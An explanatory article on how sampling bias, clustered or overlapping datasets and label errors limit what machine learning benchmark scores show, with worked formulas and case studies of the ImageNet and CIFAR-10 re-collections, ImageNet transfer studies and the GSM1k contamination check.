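# How sampling bias, overlapping datasets and label errors limit what machine learning benchmarks can show

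## What a benchmark score estimates and three ways it can mislead

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that names the objects in photographs, developers collect many photographs, record the name of the object in each, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the recorded names. These examples are the training set, and the recorded answer for each item is its label. Developers also hold back some examples as a test set. A model can memorise its training set, so only its score on items outside that set can show whether it has learned something that applies more widely.

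*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a task, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. One of its examples is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where the task is to identify the digit in each image. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right. The format dates from the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had funded years of work that began with grand promises about machine intelligence, and it wanted to know whether anything was improving. It chose narrow tasks with public data and scored competing systems on unseen items.

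People now read benchmark scores as more than results on the test items. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions. Readers care about that score mainly because they expect it to hold for other questions. The target population is the full range of cases that a claim covers. For an image classifier, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define it as every image that anyone could pass to the model. They cite 10^400 as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different 1200 × 1200 photographs a camera could take. No one can test a model on all of them, so the test items stand in for the target population.

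Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for academic researchers, warns under the heading "Don't generalise beyond the data" that a model can do very well on one dataset and not on others. Lones gives three reasons, all about how people put datasets together. The data may not represent the real world well enough, which Lones calls bias, or sampling error. Several datasets may overlap and have similar biases, in which case they are not independent evidence. And data quality may be poor, particularly in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), where "the need for quantity of data limits the amount of quality checking".

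Lones gives these warnings in one paragraph, without numbers. But each warning has a formula that lets a reader work out how much the problem may distort a score and why a bigger test set usually does not fix it. The formulas only make sense alongside the ordinary margin of error, so that comes first.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly. Its benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on exactly these items, is 80%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same item, that figure has no uncertainty. The model's generalized accuracy is the share it could expect to get right over the wider population of similar items. Any estimate of this from the 500 items has a margin of error, because another 500 of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. Both terms come from the US National Institute of Standards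 and Technology (NIST), whose *New Report* of February 2026 proposes statistical models for estimating both and warns that evaluators often report one number without saying which of the two they mean. The distinction matters for comparisons because two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

If chance alone picked the items, the typical size of the error in generalized accuracy is the standard error:

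standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of items. For 80% on 500 items this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the population value, so the evaluator reports 80% ± 3.5 points. Because of the square root, precision is expensive, and halving the margin takes four times as many items. HumanEval, a well-known test of Python coding, has only 164 problems. At 80% its margin is ±6.1 points.

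Some of this error comes from the model rather than the choice of questions, since a language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) between these two sources. In his worked example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so one third of the variance comes from the draw of questions and two thirds from the model's own randomness. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the variance from the model. The variance from the draw of questions falls only when more questions are added, and it makes NIST's intervals for generalized accuracy wider than those for benchmark accuracy.

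Researchers estimate both quantities. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat the benchmark as the whole population and use a fraction of its questions to estimate benchmark accuracy, the score a model would get on all of them. This inference is safe because the researchers control how the questions are sampled. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether compressing or speeding up a model has damaged it, instead assumes that the test items are independent draws from a single distribution. Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This assumption is usual and convenient, but the questions in most benchmarks were not drawn this way. Somebody wrote them or scraped them from a website that was easy to scrape, which makes the test set a convenience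 sample.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating a score as an estimate of expected performance: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They add that weaker versions of each condition can suffice. The standard error addresses only the third condition. Relying on it means assuming that the other two hold and that the labels are correct, since the score compares the model's answers with the recorded labels.

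Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only "items like those in the benchmark", which may be a much narrower population than the one the claim is about. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a hypothetical coding test whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores are stable from run to run and pass every internal check, but the best models are those that had the site in their training data, a problem that a narrower interval would not fix.

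### Selection: when easy items are more likely to get in

Selection bias arises when an item's chance of entering the test set is related to how hard the item is for the model. Photographs that turn up first in an image search tend to show their object large and in good light. Questions with a short, checkable answer are easier to collect than others. In both cases, a model may do better on the test set than in the population. Conversely, if the builders throw out every item that existing models answer easily, those models' scores on the remaining items will understate what they can do.

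The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the size of the error, which he published as *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). Meng had opinion surveys and administrative records in mind, but the algebra applies to any average. Take a population of N items. For each item let G be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the item is in the test set and 0 if not. The test score is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R, and the average of R is simply f, the share of the population that is in the test set. Subtract the true accuracy, which is the average of G, and what remains is the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable like R is √(f(1 − f)). So:

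score − true accuracy = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between an item being in the test set and the model answering it correctly, and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores. For a model with accuracy p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.4 at 80% accuracy. The formula holds without any assumption about probability.

If a test set has 500 items from a population of a million, f is 0.0005 and the middle factor is 44.7. With ρ = 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 44.7 × 0.4 = 0.089, or 9 percentage points, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 89%. The standard error of 1.8 points does not reflect this error. The effective sample size does, because it is the number of independent random items that would give the same precision. Meng's formula for it, f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², gives about 20 for these 500 items.

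A random draw keeps ρ at around 1/√N, not exactly zero. For a million items that is 0.001, which gives an error of 1.8 points in the identity, the familiar standard error. The advantage of random sampling is that it keeps the correlation lower than anyone could by choosing items carefully. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it.

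A correlation of 0.005 is somewhat larger than it sounds, because ρ cannot be large when the test set is such a tiny part of the population. With 500 items from a million and 80% accuracy across the population, the maximum is about 0.011, reached only if the model gets every test item right. At ρ = 0.005, an item the model gets right is about twice as likely to enter the test set as one it gets wrong. A bias of that size is noticeable but plausible for a set of photographs from the first page of search results.

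Goldman and Tsotsos apply the identity to image test sets and conclude that there is little statistical foundation for judging models by withheld test sets. Part of their case is solid. Dataset builders typically fix a list of classes and fill each with whatever a search engine or a photographer supplies. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it has a poor record against good random samples. But the paper's estimate that an evaluator would have to test on half of all possible images to be confident of coming within 5 points is unsound. It keeps ρ at 0.1 however small the sample is, and by the paper's own bound a small sample cannot have so large a correlation. The worst case would require a collector who picks only items that the model gets right, or only items it gets wrong. Meng considers such mathematical limits far looser than anything likely in practice. Goldman and Tsotsos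 also restrict their argument to uses where someone must show that a failure rate lies below a fixed threshold, and they allow exceptions. For example, all the X-rays that one hospital took in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. Extending the result to other hospitals requires a further assumption.

Selection bias may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their individual scores. The identity also holds when G is the difference between two models' results on an item. The error in the gap then depends on whether the selection favours items on which one model beats the other. A selection that raises both models' scores by the same amount doesn't change the gap, but whether real selections do this is an empirical question.

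### Dependence: when items or datasets have a common origin

Many test items come in clusters that share an origin. Reading tests have several questions about one passage, and coding tests such as SWE-bench include many bugs from one code repository. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of the questions about it, so a second question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one.

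How much less depends on the size of the clusters, m, and on the correlation r between the scores of two items in the same cluster. If the passage makes no difference, r is 0. If the model always gets all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, r is 1. The variance of the average score then grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

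If the n items are independent, the variance of their average score is σ²/n. In clusters of m items, each item's score is also correlated with the scores of m − 1 others, and each ordered pair adds r × σ² to the variance of the sum. There are n(m − 1) such pairs, so dividing the variance of the sum by n² gives the average a variance of σ²/n × (1 + (m − 1)r). The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r.

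Real clusters differ in size, and r is not known beforehand, so Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. For each pair of items in the same cluster, the evaluator multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score. The evaluator then sums these products across all clusters, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average score. The square root of this total is the clustered standard error. When all clusters are the same size, this calculation gives the same design effect as before.

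Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, each in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Effective questions |
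|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but yields about a third as much information. It has around 16 questions per passage, and its clustered standard error is 3.05 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.54 between scores on questions about the same passage. More questions on the same passages would hardly help. The effective number of questions is now 1,030 and could not exceed about 1,090, the number of passages divided by that correlation. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in the technical report on the Llama 3 models were probably too narrow for reading tests.

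When a benchmark's items come from many clusters, such as hospitals or websites, the clustering widens the uncertainty around the score without changing its expected value. When all the items come from a single cluster, no formula can estimate from the data how much the score would differ at another hospital or website, and anything peculiar to that one source biases the score.

Lones warns about overlap between whole datasets, and the same arithmetic applies to datasets as to items. If results on five datasets correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the five count as 5/3, or fewer than two, independent datasets. Good results on all five are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

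Overlap between training and test data misleads in a different way, by inflating the score. Lones gives the examples of training and test photographs all taken outdoors on the same sunny day, and of images all taken with the same piece of equipment. A model can then rely on quirks of the weather or the machine, and the test will not reveal it. The medical study *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models* measured one version of this effect by deliberately introducing the error. Randomly splitting each patient's data points between the training and test sets raised the F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases) by 21.8%, although the models were no better at judging new patients.

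### Wrong labels

Meng's identity holds only if the recorded values can be trusted, and labels often can't be. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), the survey Lones refers readers to for his three warnings, describes how researchers came to see skilled annotation as slow and expensive and moved to large amounts of web data with labels from non-expert crowdworkers. The resulting datasets are too large for anyone to examine thoroughly.

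To see what wrong labels do to a score, divide the test items into those with a correct label and those with a wrong one. Let e be the share of wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and q the rate at which the model's answer agrees with the label where the label is wrong. Then:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × q

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that gets 95% of the correctly labelled items right and never agrees with a wrong label scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. A model that makes no mistakes scores 95%. More generally, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a score above 1 − e is a bad sign, because a model can only reach it by reproducing some of the errors. This can happen if the benchmark's answers were in the model's training data, or if the same labelling procedure produced both the training and test sets and made the same kinds of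 mistakes in both.

Whether the score is too high or too low depends on how q compares with t, the share of wrongly labelled items that the model answers correctly. The measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by e × (q − t), so the error is never larger than e, and it is negative for a good model that does not reproduce the wrong labels. Having 3% bad labels is unlikely to change anyone's conclusions about a model with a true accuracy of 60%, but it matters for a strong model. At a = 97%, with e = 3% and q = 0, the model is marked wrong on 5.9% of the items, about half of them because the label is wrong.

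Label errors can also reverse a ranking. With e still at 5%, a model with a = 96% and q = 5% has a measured score of 91.5%, while a model with a = 94% and q = 60% scores 92.3%. The worse model scores higher because, relative to the better one, it gains 2.75 points by matching wrong labels more often and loses only 1.9 points on the correctly labeled items. Label errors cancel out in comparisons, as evaluators often hope, when the models have the same q, but there is no particular reason to expect this of two models with different training data.

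The formula requires every item to have one right answer. Paullada and colleagues cite work in which this fails, either because a photograph contains several objects but can have only one label, or because careful annotators disagree. In such cases e depends on who judges the labels, and a model may lose points for a defensible answer.

### What a larger test set changes

The following table shows results for a model with a true accuracy of 80% as the test set grows a hundredfold. Each column applies one problem by itself. In the cluster column, all items are about the same 50 passages, with r = 0.54. In the selection column, items the model can answer are twice as likely to enter the test set as items it can't. In the label column, 5% of the labels are wrong. The model answers 80% of those items correctly, and its answers never match the wrong labels.

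| Items | 95% margin, random items (points) | 95% margin, 50 passages (points) | Shift from selection (points) | Shift from wrong labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±3.5 | ±8.5 | +8.9 | −4.0 |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | ±8.2 | +8.9 | −4.0 |
| 50,000 | ±0.35 | ±8.2 | +8.9 | −4.0 |

Adding test items reduces chance error because lucky and unlucky draws cancel out, but it doesn't reduce the other errors because the new items repeat the faults of the old ones. The collector keeps searching in the same place, the annotator keeps misreading the same instruction, and the new questions are about passages already in the test.

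The selection column is consistent with Meng's identity, in which a larger f reduces the error if ρ stays the same. When the collector keeps a fixed two-to-one preference and the test set is a small part of the population, ρ grows in proportion to √f, which cancels that reduction. The effective sample size is 20 for the 500 items and about 20 for the 50,000.

A larger test set can therefore mislead its users more than a small one, because the reported margin shrinks around the wrong value. With this selection, an evaluator reports 89% ± 3 from 500 items and 88.9% ± 0.3 from 50,000. The second result is just as wrong but looks much more authoritative. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In his example, the 2016 US presidential election, he used a large survey to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump.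 With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on the same paradox, attributes the mistake to error bars that cover only the sampling error when they should cover the total error.

r is the only quantity in these formulas that can be calculated from a model's item-by-item results. To estimate e, someone has to recheck the labels on a sample of the items. Meng points out that ρ cannot be estimated from the test set, even in principle, because every item there has the same value of R, so R cannot correlate with anything. Estimating ρ requires knowing how the items were chosen or having a better sample to compare them with.

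## ImageNet: collecting the test set a second time

Researchers can check an image benchmark by repeating the procedure that produced it and comparing the two results, since nobody has a random sample of all photographs to compare it with. The most thorough attempt concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to measure progress in computer vision for over a decade. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, a result that Freiesleben and Zezulka place at the centre of the deep learning revolution. Seven years later, image models scored lower by about the same amount on a second test set, built by the same procedure, than on the original.

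### How ImageNet's builders chose the pictures

The full ImageNet has more than 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 classes. Most papers use the subset from the 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. The organisers never released the labels of the official test pictures, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, which has become the test set in practice.

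*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet was built in two stages. In the first, the builders took classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered each class's synonyms into image search engines. For the class "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog". They labeled each picture with the class whose search had returned it.

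Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the candidate pictures. Each worker saw the definition of one class and a grid of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained an object of that class, regardless of what else was in view. A picture entered ImageNet if a convincing majority of the workers who saw it clicked on it. Nobody asked the workers to name what they saw, and they didn't know what the other classes were.

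A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who click on it, which is high when the picture plainly shows its class. Filtering on selection frequency removes mislabeled pictures, as intended, but it also removes correctly labeled pictures of whippets that are far away or half hidden. Models also misclassify such pictures more often, so the filter introduces selection bias.

### The replication of 2019

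Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out to measure a different problem. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score, so after ten years some of the progress might be a fit to those particular 50,000 pictures. They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + chance

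The adaptivity gap is how much tuning on the old pictures has raised the old score above the model's accuracy on the population those pictures came from. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on that population and its accuracy on the population the new pictures came from. Chance is the variation in the new score that depends on which pictures happened to be drawn, and with 10,000 new pictures it is at most about 1 point either way.

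To keep the distribution gap small, the team closely followed ImageNet's original collection process. It searched Flickr, the source of nearly all the original validation pictures, mostly for uploads from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. It sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" order might rely on models trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise. This produced 208,145 candidates. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each one, in grids that also contained original validation pictures, so the same workers supplied selection frequencies for both sets.

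For each class, the team sorted the original pictures into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's original pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new pictures came from that band. Before running any model, the team inspected every picture and replaced faulty ones over 33 rounds. The new set, now usually called ImageNet-v2, had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals.

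The same group re-collected CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its builders had picked the pictures from a pool of 80 million web images filed under search keywords, and much of that pool was still unused. Recht and colleagues matched the original mix of keywords, in which "stealth bomber", for example, was the most common keyword in the airplane class. One author took the role of the original project's student labellers, and another took that of the researchers who had checked their work. They collected 2,000 new pictures.

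| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the original | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | A VGG network | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest on the original | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |

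Most ImageNet models lost between 11 and 14 points, and CIFAR-10 models between 3 and 15. The order of the models hardly changed. Near neighbours did swap places: PNASNet had led a rival by 0.4 points on the old pictures, and both got 72.2% on the new ones. Straight lines fit the results well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

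Both slopes are above one, so a model that scored one point higher on the old pictures scored, on average, more than one point higher on the new ones. If the gains had come from tuning to the old pictures, later models would have improved less on the new set than on the old, and the slopes would be below one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap caused most of the drop, but they could not rule out a kind of tuning that lowers every model's score on the new set by the same number of points.

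The slopes don't show that better models cope better with new pictures, though, because a uniformly harder test would produce slopes above one by itself. In the paper's own model of the data, each picture has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer follows a cumulative normal curve in the difference between the two. If all the pictures get harder by the same amount, a model near 98% loses far fewer points than a model near 80%, because the curve is flatter near the top. Converting the accuracies in the table to positions on that curve makes the drops nearly equal within each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the best model falls by 0.45 standard deviations and the weakest by 0.50. On ImageNet, AlexNet falls by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. The slopes are still evidence against heavy tuning, which would have made the drop much larger for the later models.

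It is odd that the new pictures were harder for models, because they otherwise looked like the old ones. A network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures in each set that were hardest for models, and on average they were slightly more accurate on the new ones.

The best clue came from two more ImageNet test sets that the team drew from the same Flickr candidates with different rules.

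| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any pictures at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have hand-checked labels, and an evaluator could defend any of them as a test of the same 1,000 classes. Yet the choice of rule changes the average score by 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard type of image model at the time) developed after AlexNet. If we interpolate between the table's rows, the original pictures were about as easy for the models as new pictures with a selection frequency of 0.9, even though the originals' own selection frequency was only 0.71.

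### Why matching on a few votes picks harder pictures

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained most of this puzzle in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten votes are a small sample, so a picture that 80% of all possible workers would accept may well get six votes out of ten, or all ten. For any given picture, these errors are as likely to be too high as too low.

Chance errors in the vote counts cause bias once someone uses the counts to select pictures. The Flickr candidates are mostly poor pictures because nobody has filtered them, while the original pictures have already passed a filter. A high count among the candidates therefore often belongs to a mediocre picture that got extra votes by chance, while the same count among the originals usually belongs to a good picture. Matching the two sets by count pairs good pictures with lucky mediocre ones. If ten new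 workers voted, the lucky pictures would on average get fewer votes, an effect called regression to the mean.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every picture is either clear or doubtful, and workers accept a clear one 90% of the time and a doubtful one 60% of the time. Clear pictures make up 80% of the original set and 20% of the candidate pool, and ten workers vote on each picture.

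| Yes votes out of ten | Originals with this count (%) | Clear pictures among those originals (%) | Clear pictures among candidates with this count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.0 | 99.6 | 93.5 |
| 9 | 31.8 | 97.5 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 86.5 | 28.6 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 51.6 | 6.3 |
| 6 or fewer | 13.4 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

The builder of the new set chooses candidates so that their vote counts exactly match the distribution in the second column. Multiplying that column by the last one and adding up the rows shows that 54% of the pictures in the new set are clear, compared with 80% in the original. A model that gets 85% of clear pictures and 55% of doubtful ones right scores 79% on the original set and 71% on the new one. The builder cannot detect the difference between the sets from the votes, since both average 8.4 out of ten. If the pictures were voted on again, the originals would average 8.4 and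 the new ones 7.6.

Collecting more votes per picture reduces the problem slowly. In the simplest model that Engstrom and colleagues analyse, selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Selection frequencies for the original test pictures follow the same distribution with α raised by one. If n workers vote on each picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, 29% of the set looks like the pool after ten votes per picture, and 9% after forty.

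The comparison of 0.73 with 0.71 had looked reassuring because the averages came from the same votes that had decided which pictures were included. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping only those that landed heads every time. Every recorded flip of the kept coins is heads, and only flipping them again reveals that they are fair.

So they collected new votes from 40 workers per picture, with old and new pictures mixed in the same grids. On average, workers selected the originals 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-v2 pictures 80.7% of the time. The new pictures, which had led by 2 points in 2019, now trailed by 4.5. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because only workers with a good record could take part this time. But the workers could not tell the two sets apart, so the difference between them is credible. The 2019 votes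 also show signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those votes per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

The last step was to estimate how models would score on ImageNet-v2 if its pictures had the originals' true selection frequencies. Giving more weight to new pictures with high frequencies in the 40 votes cut the average gap from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so some bias remains in that figure. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Modelling the noise in the votes directly reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope of the line between old and new accuracy fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

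The figure of 3.6 depends on assumptions about the shape of the curves, but the simple reweighting makes few assumptions and already removes half the gap. The remaining gap could come from tuning to the old test set, a real change in the pictures, or further selection. Selection could still matter because the original pictures satisfied one group of workers around 2010 and another years later, while the new ones had to satisfy only the later group. Engstrom and colleagues cannot separate these possibilities. Their correction also doesn't change the 2019 finding that models do much worse on pictures that fewer people recognise immediately.

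A more recent re-collection, published in 2025, dropped the visual filter. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt searched for ImageNet's classes in the captions of LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, and built a set called LAIONet from the matches. Models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on LAIONet. Their explanation is that a caption carries little information about how a picture looks, so choosing by caption cannot favour typical-looking pictures as choosing by eye does. They consider ImageNet's pictures stereotypical and overly simple examples of their classes. If so, a high score on the original validation set overstates how well a model recognises those classes in web pictures generally.

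### Pictures with several right answers

The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures were told to ignore objects other than the one they were checking for, and this affects what the score measures. Tsipras and colleagues used the guesses of ten models to gather possible labels for 10,000 validation pictures. They asked new workers to choose one label for every object in each picture and to say which object was the main one. More than a fifth of the pictures, 2,156, contained objects from two or more ImageNet classes.

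On these pictures, model accuracy was about 10 points lower. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture, because the models had mostly been naming something that was there. These pictures make up a fifth of the set, so accepting only one label lowers a model's overall score by about 2 points. This is separate from the effect of ImageNet's plainly wrong labels, which also cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

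The rule can also help models. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the label. Someone who recognised every object in such a picture would still have to guess which one the label named. Models guess far better than chance. For example, in many pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the most prominent object is a military uniform, which is also an ImageNet class. A model can learn that a uniform together with a spiked helmet means "pickelhaube" in this dataset. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task, and it is useless outside ImageNet.

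These effects matter more as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models against new labels that allow several answers per picture. It found a strong linear relation between old and new accuracy for the weaker half of the models and a looser one for the rest. Several of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. At that level, a model may gain another point on the original labels by recognising the contents of pictures better or by predicting the old labelling procedure better, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

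### Whether rankings survive when levels do not

All the re-collections show that a model's ImageNet score poorly predicts the percentage of other pictures it will get right. Many researchers now make the weaker claim instead that a model that does better than another on ImageNet will also do better elsewhere.

The strongest support comes from *ImageNot* (2024), for which Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet and otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained well-known ImageNet architectures (network designs) on it from scratch. The architectures came out in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about as much as it had there. Salaudeen and Hardt contrast this with absolute accuracy, which typically drops sharply after even small changes to a dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on this result, LAIONet and a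 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, in which the order of 16 ImageNet models carried over almost perfectly to other image tasks. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates, and that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress.

Kornblith later co-wrote the main opposing evidence, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found that all 12 datasets in the 2019 study came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. If this common origin makes results on them correlate at 0.5, the 12 datasets provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

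Fang and colleagues therefore chose six datasets collected for practical purposes. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained each one further on each dataset with extensive tuning, and measured how much the score improved per extra point of ImageNet accuracy. The slopes below show this improvement for models above 70% on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

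| Dataset | Pictures | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in cells | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals, from automatic cameras | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin lesions | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Crop leaves | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Retinas of people with diabetes | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 0.00 |

With a slope of 0.02, going from 70% to 83% on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of about a quarter of a point in recognising diseased cassava leaves. For the retina pictures, at least, the models had not reached the limit of what the data allow, which could have explained small gains. Altering the training pictures in more varied ways raised agreement with the doctors' grades by 0.03 on a scale that ends at 1, and the winning entry in a public competition on the same data scored well above all the models that Fang and colleagues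 submitted. Among those, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

*LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that link images with text, also shows the limits of ranking models by ImageNet accuracy. That ranking is the same for every task, but the models' true order changes from dataset to dataset, most visibly when the images are not natural photographs.

The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they compare different sets of models. Salaudeen and Hardt rank a handful of landmark architectures, published over many years and far apart in accuracy. Fang and colleagues also find strong upward trends when they include weak models such as AlexNet, and the slopes are flat only among models that are already good. Models with a large lead on ImageNet have usually been better on other web photographs and often on other kinds of picture,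 but a lead of a point or two between recent models is little evidence of which will do better on retinal or satellite images. A hospital choosing between such models would need to test them on its own images.

However, Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Tuggener and colleagues tested 500 architectures on another group of datasets, several of them not from the web. When the models were trained from scratch, as in ImageNot, their accuracy on these datasets correlated poorly with their accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation was stronger when the models were first trained on ImageNet. Identical rankings on one new dataset, even a very different one, are therefore weak evidence that rankings hold in general.

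### GSM1k: new questions for language models

Rankings of language models can also change if some models were trained on the test questions, a problem that hardly arises with ImageNet. The image models in the 2019 replication learned from a fixed set of training pictures. Developers of language models collect their own training text, much of it from the web, and it may include questions from a public benchmark. Such contamination can raise one model's score without affecting another's.

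GSM8k is a widely used set of grade school math word problems. To measure how much scores on it reflect memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a new set, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers looked at examples from GSM8k and wrote new problems of similar difficulty. To check whether the two sets could be told apart, Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. Participants chose correctly in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing gives 20%. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing.

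Zhang and colleagues name the Phi and Mistral families among the many models that scored lower on the new problems. The ImageNet-v2 results show that a lower score on new questions is not enough to prove memorisation. The new CIFAR-10 pictures also looked much like the old ones. A trained network could barely tell the two sets apart, and people labelled the hardest pictures in each about equally well, but models still lost up to 15 points on the new ones. So problems that look the same to people may be slightly harder for models.

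How the drop varies across models is more informative than its size. Harder questions lower the scores of models of similar ability by similar amounts. This happened with the new pictures, where image models all stayed close to one line when their new scores were plotted against their old ones. Contamination moves particular models away from that line. If a model family scores well below others that had the same GSM8k score, it was probably trained on some of the old problems or close copies of them, and its GSM8k ranking was too high.

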